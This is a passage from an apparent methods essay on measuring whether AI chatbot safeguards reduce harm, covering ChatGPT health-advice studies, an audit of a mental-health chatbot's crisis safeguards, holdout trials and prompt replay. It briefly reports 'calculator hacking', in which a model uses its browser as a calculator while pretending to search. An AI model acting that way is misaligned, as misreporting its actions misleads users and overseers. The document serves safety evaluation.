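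A randomised trial would give a clearer answer, but it would leave some users free to make such images of people who never agreed to take part. The company could instead test the restriction on stored requests without publishing the results.

### Health advice from successive versions of ChatGPT

Outside researchers can sometimes study private conversations by asking users to donate them. Roy Chowdhury and Garimella (2026), in *How Safe Is ChatGPT Health Advice?*, collected the ChatGPT histories of 1,252 people in India, Nigeria, Brazil and Pakistan, which contained 15,555 conversations about health. A language model from another company scored the safety of each answer from 1 to 7. The study counted a conversation as high-risk if any answer scored 3 or below, and about one in five health conversations met that threshold.

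The data record which version of ChatGPT answered, so the researchers could compare versions. The table shows the share of high-risk conversations for the oldest main version and the two newest.

| Country | GPT-3.5 | GPT-5.1 | GPT-5.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| India | 10.9% | 28.9% | 13.8% |
| Brazil | 6.2% | 34.6% | 29.7% |
| Nigeria | 4.6% | 30.4% | 10.0% |
| Pakistan | 22.2% | 37.1% | 23.7% |

The share rose with each version up to GPT-5.1, though it was almost the same for GPT-4o and GPT-5. The figures for GPT-5.2 are the least reliable because they come from only 30 to 282 conversations per country.

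The researchers claim that risk did not decline as OpenAI upgraded ChatGPT. This describes the answers people received, and it doesn't follow that the newer models are less safe. GPT-5.1 wasn't available in 2023, so the comparison between models is partly a comparison between periods. People may have brought more serious problems to ChatGPT as they came to trust it. That could matter a lot, since 40% to 48% of conversations about managing a condition were high-risk, compared with 8% to 12% of those seeking general health information.

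The pattern remained after the researchers adjusted for question type and country. The 240 people who asked both GPT-5 and GPT-5.1 about health had high-risk conversations 19.0% of the time with GPT-5 and 27.8% with GPT-5.1. Comparing the same users rules out lasting differences between them as an explanation, but not changes in their lives. Someone who asked about a mild symptom in September may have had a diagnosis by December. Roy Chowdhury and Garimella acknowledge that they "cannot fully separate the model from the moment".

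The scoring method could also produce a rise by itself, because each conversation gets the score of its worst answer. If each answer independently has a 3% chance of being high-risk, 14% of conversations with five answers will be high-risk, and 26% of those with ten. Newer models would therefore look worse if they kept people talking for longer, even if their answers were no riskier. The researchers mention longer conversations as a possible cause of the trend. Comparing rates per answer, or only the first answer in each conversation, would help test this.

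The rate also depends on the information given to the judge. For 5,657 of the conversations, the researchers scored the same answers again with a summary of what the user had revealed earlier, such as a chronic illness. The high-risk share rose from 29.3% to 44.9%. A safeguard that uses a user's history would need to be evaluated with this kind of scoring, or the evaluation could miss most of the benefit.

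These results don't contradict OpenAI's October 2025 figures, because most of the health conversations had nothing to do with acute distress and the study's GPT-5 category combines conversations from before and after the October 3 update. Splitting that category by date and looking only at conversations about emotional wellbeing would give a closer comparison, though it would still lack a comparison group using another version at the same time. To identify the effect of a new version, the company would need to assign versions at random while both were available. Researchers who can't assign versions could put the same stored questions to several of them.

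### A mental health chatbot with every session guarded

Ash is a mental health chatbot made by Slingshot AI. Its model is trained to offer crisis resources, such as a helpline number, when a user may be at risk of suicide or self-harm. A separate classifier monitors what users write and shows a banner with similar resources. *Beyond Simulations* (Stamatis, Meyerhoff and colleagues, 2026) checked how often both safeguards failed in 20,000 real sessions from users who had agreed to share their data. Four of the paper's six authors work for Slingshot AI.

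A language model judged each session four times. If it flagged possible risk that the classifier had missed, psychologists reviewed the session. The company found that the September rule sent the psychologists too many false alarms, so it set a higher threshold in December.

| | September 2025 | December 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Sessions sampled | 10,000 | 10,000 |
| Judgements of possible risk needed for a flag | 1 of 4 | 3 of 4 |
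| Flagged sessions | 576 | 224 |
| Also detected by the classifier | 300 | 156 |
| Reviewed by psychologists | 276 | 68 |
| Risk confirmed by psychologists | 45 | 35 |
| No crisis resources given | 3 | 0 |

The paper reports a failure rate of 0.38%, or 3 of the 800 flagged sessions. That total includes 264 sessions in which the psychologists found no risk, so the safeguards could not have failed in them. The psychologists confirmed risk in 80 sessions and did not review the other 456, which the classifier had detected. The failure rate among sessions with real risk is therefore between 0.56% (3 of 536), if all 456 involved real risk, and 3.75% (3 of 80), if none did.

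This still leaves out sessions that the language model failed to flag. To look for such sessions, psychologists read a random 600 of the 20,000 sessions without knowing how the automated systems had labelled them. They found six with signs of suicide or self-harm risk, and Ash had offered crisis resources in all six. Stamatis and colleagues conclude that failures occur in at most about 0.5% of all sessions.

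That limit applies to all sessions, and only 1% of those sampled involved any risk, so a chatbot that never offered crisis resources would fail in only about 1% of all sessions. Among sessions with risk, six successes out of six are compatible with a failure rate from 0% to 46%. A random sample with 300 risky sessions and no failures would lower the upper limit to about 1%, but finding 300 risky sessions would mean reading around 30,000 sessions.

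The drop from three failures in September to none in December is not good evidence of improvement either, because it could be chance. The higher threshold doesn't explain the drop, since all three September failures would have met the December rule. That rule was met by 258 sessions in September and 224 in December. If the failure rate had not changed, three failures among these sessions would all fall in September about 15% of the time.

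Both safeguards covered every session, so the audit can measure how often they failed but not how much difference they made. In the 80 confirmed sessions that the classifier missed, Ash's model offered crisis resources in 77, which suggests that the model often works without the classifier's help. We can't infer from this what the model would have done in the 456 sessions that the classifier caught. Those sessions may have contained more explicit signs of risk, which would be easier for the model to recognise. The classifier can also switch Ash into a mode with closer monitoring, so the model's later answers may differ from what it would otherwise have written.

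The company could estimate the classifier's effect by giving the model those 456 sessions up to the moment of detection and having it answer with the classifier switched off. The paper's tests of Ash's model on published prompts can't show this effect because they were run only with the classifier off. In those tests, 6.2% of the model's answers were potentially harmful, compared with 18% to 52% for six general-purpose models.

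## What do randomised trials and replayed prompts add?

A company that has no comparison in its log can create one by withholding the safeguard from a few randomly chosen conversations, or by running stored prompts through the system again with the safeguard off.

### Holdouts and the chance of being guarded

A holdout is a randomly chosen group from which the company withholds or delays the safeguard. Suppose the software gives each conversation a 5% chance of running without the safeguard, whatever its topic, account type or wording. As with the coin toss in the first section, this random assignment gives both exchangeability and positivity by design, even if the analyst adjusts for the full text of the prompt.

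In the invented log, a 5% holdout would leave 500 of the 10,000 sensitive teen conversations unguarded. If 50 of them were harmful, the harm rate without the safeguard, which is missing from the log, would be about 10% for this group, with a 95% interval from 7.4% to 12.6%. Based on the log alone, the safeguard could have reduced the overall harm rate by anywhere from 0.44 to 10.44 percentage points. The holdout would narrow that range to about 1.2 to 1.7 points, ignoring chance variation in the other groups.

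The chance of being guarded can differ between groups, as long as the log records it. Suppose the company withholds the safeguard from half of the 70,000 everyday conversations but, because the risk is greater, from only 5% of the 20,000 sensitive adult ones. At the usual rates, 830 of the 54,000 guarded conversations would be harmful (1.54%), against 220 of the 36,000 unguarded ones (0.61%). The safeguard would seem to more than double harm, even in a randomised trial. Inverse-probability weighting corrects this by counting each unguarded everyday conversation twice and each unguarded sensitive one 20 times, which gives 1,880 harmful conversations out of 90,000. Weighting the guarded conversations in the same way gives 940, so the correct rates are 2.09% without the safeguard and 1.04% with it.

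An analyst could work out these probabilities from the topic, but not if engineers resize the holdout every few weeks or if the probability depends on a score that nobody kept. The company should therefore store the probability that applied to each conversation and the result of the draw, even when the safeguard never triggers.

### How many conversations does a trial need?

Let $p_1$ and $p_0$ be the harmful-output rates with the safeguard on and off. To have an 80% chance of detecting the difference in a test at the 5% level, each arm of the trial needs about

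$$n = (1.96 + 0.84)^2 \; \frac{p_1(1-p_1) + p_0(1-p_0)}{(p_0 - p_1)^2}$$

conversations. Halving a low rate is much harder to detect than halving a high one.

| Rates, off and on | Equal arms, conversations in each | Holdout only, if the guarded group is far larger | Equal arms, five conversations per user |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8% and 4% | 550 | 360 | 990 |
| 0.4% and 0.2% | 11,700 | 7,800 | 21,100 |

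The last column allows for users who appear more than once. If the company randomises users and each has $m$ conversations, the sample has to grow by a factor of $1 + (m-1)\rho$, where $\rho$ is the correlation between the outcomes of two conversations by the same user. With five conversations each and a correlation of 0.2, the factor is 1.8. It would be higher if a few users had far more conversations than the rest. Randomising each conversation separately avoids most of this increase but brings back the spillover between a user's conversations.

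Harm is far rarer across a whole product. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, 2026) found unsafe help with self-harm in about 5 of every 100,000 GPT-5.2 answers in real ChatGPT traffic. A trial on all traffic would need about 940,000 answers per arm to detect a halving of that rate. A company can leave most of those answers out of the comparison by running its detector silently in the holdout and including only conversations that the detector flags at the first message, before the safeguard can affect them.

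### Withholding protection

One objection to a holdout is that the company would knowingly leave people without a safeguard it believes in. This objection is most serious when the harm can't be undone, the user is a child and nobody has asked for consent. If the safeguard halves harm among teenagers, the 5% holdout would lead to about 25 extra harmful conversations on topics such as self-harm.

Medical researchers justify trials by uncertainty about which treatment is better. There is some uncertainty here too, since a safer model can also misread a teenager. But the results in adults already suggest that the safeguard helps, so I think a company could reasonably refuse this holdout.

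The objection is much weaker where the company already leaves people unguarded. In the invented log, 4,000 sensitive adult conversations went without the safeguard. Choosing those 4,000 by lottery would leave the same number unguarded, and would rule out the hidden differences in intent that could explain the whole apparent benefit. However, the company would lose any ability its rule had to pick out the riskiest conversations.

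Three other designs withhold the safeguard less. The first randomises only near a threshold. For example, the company could keep the earlier rule, which guards conversations with a risk score of at least 0.8, but toss a coin for scores between 0.75 and 0.85. Some conversations just above the threshold would lose the safeguard, but some just below would gain it. With 5,000 conversations on each side, and if the earlier trends in harm continued across the threshold, the trial would cause only about 12 extra harmful conversations. Its 95% interval for the 3-point effect would run from about 2.2 to 3.8 points, half as wide as the regression discontinuity interval from the same number of conversations.

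Another option is to randomise the order of launch. Companies often release changes in stages anyway. *When Generic Prompt Improvements Hurt* (2026), a guide to testing language model applications, recommends giving a changed prompt to only 5–10% of traffic at first and monitoring for problems over 24 to 48 hours. If the company picks the first users at random, this stage is also a randomised trial, although two days may be too short to detect rare harms.

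The third option is to give everyone a safeguard but randomise between two versions. Only this option would suit the sensitive teen conversations, but it only measures which version works better. It also needs more data, because two versions usually differ less than a safeguard and no safeguard. Distinguishing a 5% rate from a 4% rate takes about 6,700 conversations per arm.

| Design | What it estimates | What stays unidentified |
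|---|---|---|
| Holdout from all eligible conversations | The average effect over all of them | Effects that appear only after the trial ends |
| Lottery near the threshold | The average effect for scores in that band | The effect at higher and lower scores |
| Random order of launch | The effect during the delay, among those still to receive the safeguard | Long-term effects, and effects in groups that already have it |
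| Two versions | The difference between the versions | The effect of either version compared with none, in every group |

### Running stored prompts again

Replay means running a system on stored prompts to see what it would have produced. A chatbot company can give the same prompt to its default model and its safer model and read both answers. Doctors can't do this, because a patient can't go back and take a different dose. In *APRIL*, Mandyam, Limaye and colleagues (2025) instead used language models to predict what hospital patients' blood test results would have been on other doses of potassium.

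For the sensitive teen conversations, the company could run the 10,000 stored first messages through the default model, show the answers only to the graders, and count the harmful ones. This would estimate the missing rate, at least for first answers, without leaving any teenager unprotected.

Replaying prompts is enough if graders can judge harm from the text. But if the outcome is an effect on the user, such as feeling worse, nobody can observe it for an answer that no user received. Jin and Syrgkanis combine replay with a small randomised experiment to address this problem.

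### Scores from an experiment, answers from replay

Their diagram has five variables: the context $X$, such as the prompt, an unrecorded user state $U$, the model $A$, its output $M$ and the outcome $Y$. The user's state is the hidden confounder described earlier, with arrows to $A$ and $Y$. The model affects the outcome only through its output, along the path $A \to M \to Y$. There is no arrow from $U$ to $M$, because the model receives the prompt but not the user's state. They make five assumptions.

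1. The experiment chooses the model at random.
2. Replay produces outputs with the same probabilities as real use would, and the experiment covers the kinds of output that replay produces.
3. The same user would respond to the same output in the same way in the log, in the experiment and under the policy being evaluated.
4. Given the context and the model, the output is unrelated to the user's hidden state. This limits the theorem to a single round of prompt and answer.
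5. The contexts in the experiment represent the population of interest.

Let $r^*(x, m)$ be the average outcome in the experiment when context $x$ meets output $m$. The theorem is that the average outcome under model $a$ is

$$\mu(a) = E_{X}\Big[\, E_{M \sim p_{\text{sim}}(\cdot \mid X, a)}\big[\, r^*(X, M)\,\big]\Big],$$

where $p_{\text{sim}}$ is the distribution of replayed outputs. The experiment supplies a score for each kind of answer, replay shows how often each model gives it, and the formula averages the scores.

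Suppose that in an experiment 2% of users feel worse after a referral to a helpline, 10% after a vague answer and 40% after an explicit one. On replayed prompts, the default model gives these answers 70%, 20% and 10% of the time, and the safer model 90%, 9% and 1%. The average rate of feeling worse, weighted by how often each model gives each answer, is 7.4% for the default model and 3.1% for the safer one, so the safer model lowers the rate by 4.3 percentage points.

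In the proof, random choice makes $U$ unrelated to $A$ given $X$, and under the fourth assumption the output adds no information about $U$. Users who received a given answer in the experiment are therefore a fair sample of all users with that context, so $r^*$ is a fair score. The third assumption lets us apply this score to the policy of interest, the second lets us use replayed outputs in place of real ones, and the fifth justifies the final average.

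The formula does not use the log. In the log, people who like short answers may choose a model known for them and rate them kindly, so an answer's average rating depends on who received it. Different values of $r^*$ could produce the same log, so no amount of logged data can identify $r^*$ by itself. But the log can still make the estimate more precise. An analyst can use it to learn roughly how wording relates to outcomes, then use the experiment to estimate a correction. If the scores learned from the log are all too low by about the same amount, a few hundred experimental outcomes may be enough to estimate that amount, whereas learning every score from scratch would take many more.

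The theorem covers only models included in the experiment. For those models, random assignment already identifies the average outcome without replay, so replay again mainly adds precision. Replay could be used more ambitiously to score a model that the experiment left out, since $r^*$ depends on the answer and not on which model wrote it. This would suit the sensitive teen conversations, where the company could randomise between two versions of the safeguard and then score replayed answers from the default model. But if the default model sometimes gives explicit answers that neither guarded version ever gives, the method would fail for those answers, which matter most.

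Jin and Syrgkanis compared six ways of combining the sources. In one benchmark, 20 systems had each summarised 48 news articles, and the researchers resampled the graded summaries to create artificial logs and experiments. The table gives the average loss, on a scale from 0 to 1, from using the model each method chose instead of the best one.

| Method | Log 2,000, experiment 20 | Log 2,000, experiment 200 | Log 20,000, experiment 20 | Log 20,000, experiment 200 |
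|---|---|---|---|---|
| Experiment only | 0.0170 | 0.0121 | 0.0140 | 0.0118 |
| Log only | 0.0128 | 0.0128 | 0.0123 | 0.0123 |
| Both, with weights chosen on the experiment | 0.0128 | 0.0128 | 0.0120 | 0.0120 |

Using the log helped when there were 20 experimental outcomes, but with 200 the experiment alone did slightly better. Across all 48 settings, the method that pooled both sources ranked best on average and the log alone came second, so the confounding built into this benchmark had little effect. The differences between methods are also small. The experiment-only method ignores the log, so its two figures for 20 outcomes, 0.0170 and 0.0140, presumably differ by chance, and that gap is larger than most gaps between methods.

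In a second benchmark, on software fixes, the best method depended on how much the score rewarded fixing the bug rather than writing a tidy patch. Neither benchmark included a live experiment, and Jin and Syrgkanis say they compare estimators and don't test the theorem directly.

### When the conversation would have gone differently

The fourth assumption fails when a conversation has several rounds. If we replay a user's fifth message, the context includes four earlier answers that another model may have written, and the user's replies to them. In a guarded conversation, those answers came from the safer model. Replaying the fifth message with the safeguard off would therefore start from a safer conversation than an unguarded user would have reached, and would probably understate the harm.

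Anthropic runs a test with the opposite slant. It has newer models continue real conversations about suicide and self-harm that users shared through a feedback button, some of which older Claude models had handled badly. Claude Opus 4.5 responded appropriately 91% of the time, Sonnet 4.5 73% and the older Opus 4.1 36%. Anthropic notes that this measures whether a model can recover from a bad start, not how likely it is to respond well from the beginning of a conversation.

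The problem is worse for agents, because their later steps depend on the results of their earlier actions. *The Replay Gap* (Gonuguntla, 2026) measured it with a small and a large model fixing software bugs. One model worked on a bug to the end. Gonuguntla then went back to a point 30% or 70% of the way through, restored the files as they were then and let the other model take over. In a control branch, the original model continued from the same point. The experiment produced 717 usable pairs of branches from about 900 runs.

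The table shows what share of the original record's steps after the branching point remained valid, meaning they came before the new run first did something different.

| Switch | Branching point | Valid after the switch | Valid with the same model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small to large | 30% | 3.2% | 27.3% |
| Small to large | 70% | 34.4% | 62.7% |
| Large to small | 30% | 8.0% | 73.8% |
| Large to small | 70% | 39.4% | 85.8% |

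The controls matter because even the same model often responded differently when rerun on settings meant to remove randomness. Switching models made a large further difference. After an early switch, the old record covers almost none of the situations the new model would have encountered.

Gonuguntla also tested whether logs could predict success, by assuming that a switched run would end the way the second model's own logged run had ended. The predictions were right 97% to 100% of the time, but only because nearly every run failed. The method missed all three switched runs that succeeded and predicted two successes that didn't happen. Always predicting failure would have got those last two right. With only five such cases, this result is much less well established than the divergence in actions. It could also differ for stronger agents, since both models solved at most 3% of the bugs in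 their unswitched runs.

Reweighting the log doesn't fix it. The standard correction multiplies together a ratio of probabilities for every step. If a new model had an 80% chance of repeating each logged action, it would repeat an entire 50-step run about once in 70,000 tries. Xiang and colleagues describe the same problem for long texts, where the steps are words or parts of words, and add that companies selling access to a model often don't reveal the probabilities.

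Replay also keeps users' messages fixed, so it misses the retries and departures described earlier. A trial that randomises users captures these reactions while it runs, provided the log links each user's chats.

### OpenAI's replays before release

OpenAI has measured how much these problems matter for ordinary ChatGPT conversations. Williams and colleagues took stored conversations from one model, cut each off after a user message and had the next model write the reply. An automated grader counted 20 kinds of bad behaviour in the replies. The researchers used these counts to forecast how often the next model would show each behaviour in real use, and later compared the forecasts with the actual rates. They analysed about 1.3 million conversations from four GPT-5 models. For GPT-5.4, they fixed the final forecasts after its release but before looking at the outcomes.

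According to OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026), forecasts from replayed prompts were typically wrong by a factor of 1.5. When a rate changed by at least half between models, replay predicted the direction correctly 84% of the time. But for GPT-5.4, assuming that every rate would stay the same did about as well overall. The worst forecast was for "calculator hacking", in which the model uses its browser as a calculator while pretending to search. Replay predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 answers, but the real rate was 35.2.

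The researchers then separated two sources of error. First, they replayed GPT-5.4 on its own conversations. This should reproduce its real rates, so any gap shows that the replay system differs from the real product, which directly tests the theorem's second assumption. Second, they compared GPT-5.4's answers on old and new conversations to see how much the prompts had changed, including the effects of its own earlier answers and of users adapting to it. The largest errors came mainly from the replay system. If that system had matched the real product exactly, the worst remaining error would have been a factor of about 2.5.

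That is encouraging for replay, since changes in prompts are the harder problem to fix. But these were model updates, and a filter that refuses requests may change users' behaviour much more. A factor of 1.5 is also a large error for judging whether a safeguard halves harm. Replaying the same prompts with the safeguard on and off should cancel some of the error, but Williams and colleagues did not test this. The method also misses events rarer than about one in 200,000 messages, according to OpenAI.

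To test agents, OpenAI uses another language model to simulate the tools' responses. Unlike the method that failed in Gonuguntla's tests, this gives the model being tested new responses to its own actions. Williams and colleagues tried it on about 120,000 coding tasks by OpenAI employees. When the simulator had the original files, the original run and examples of past tool responses, a model asked to pick the real run chose the simulated one 49.5% of the time, close to the 50% expected from guessing. Without these, the figure was 11.6%. Futurum Group's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra* reports that a later OpenAI simulation of more than 54,000 internal coding tasks produced about half as many serious warnings for GPT-6 Astra as for GPT-5.6 Sol.

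A company can also use a holdout to check its replays. Suppose it turns the safeguard off for a random sample of sensitive adult conversations, and 8% of them are harmful. Replaying first messages from the same group gives only 6%, because some harm develops later in a conversation. The holdout rate is a third higher than the replay rate, so if replay gives 7.5% for sensitive teen conversations, the same correction raises it to 10%. This method exposes no teenager to the default model, but it assumes that replay misses the same share of harm in both groups. If teenagers are more likely than adults to keep talking after a bad first answer, the true rate would be higher than 10%.
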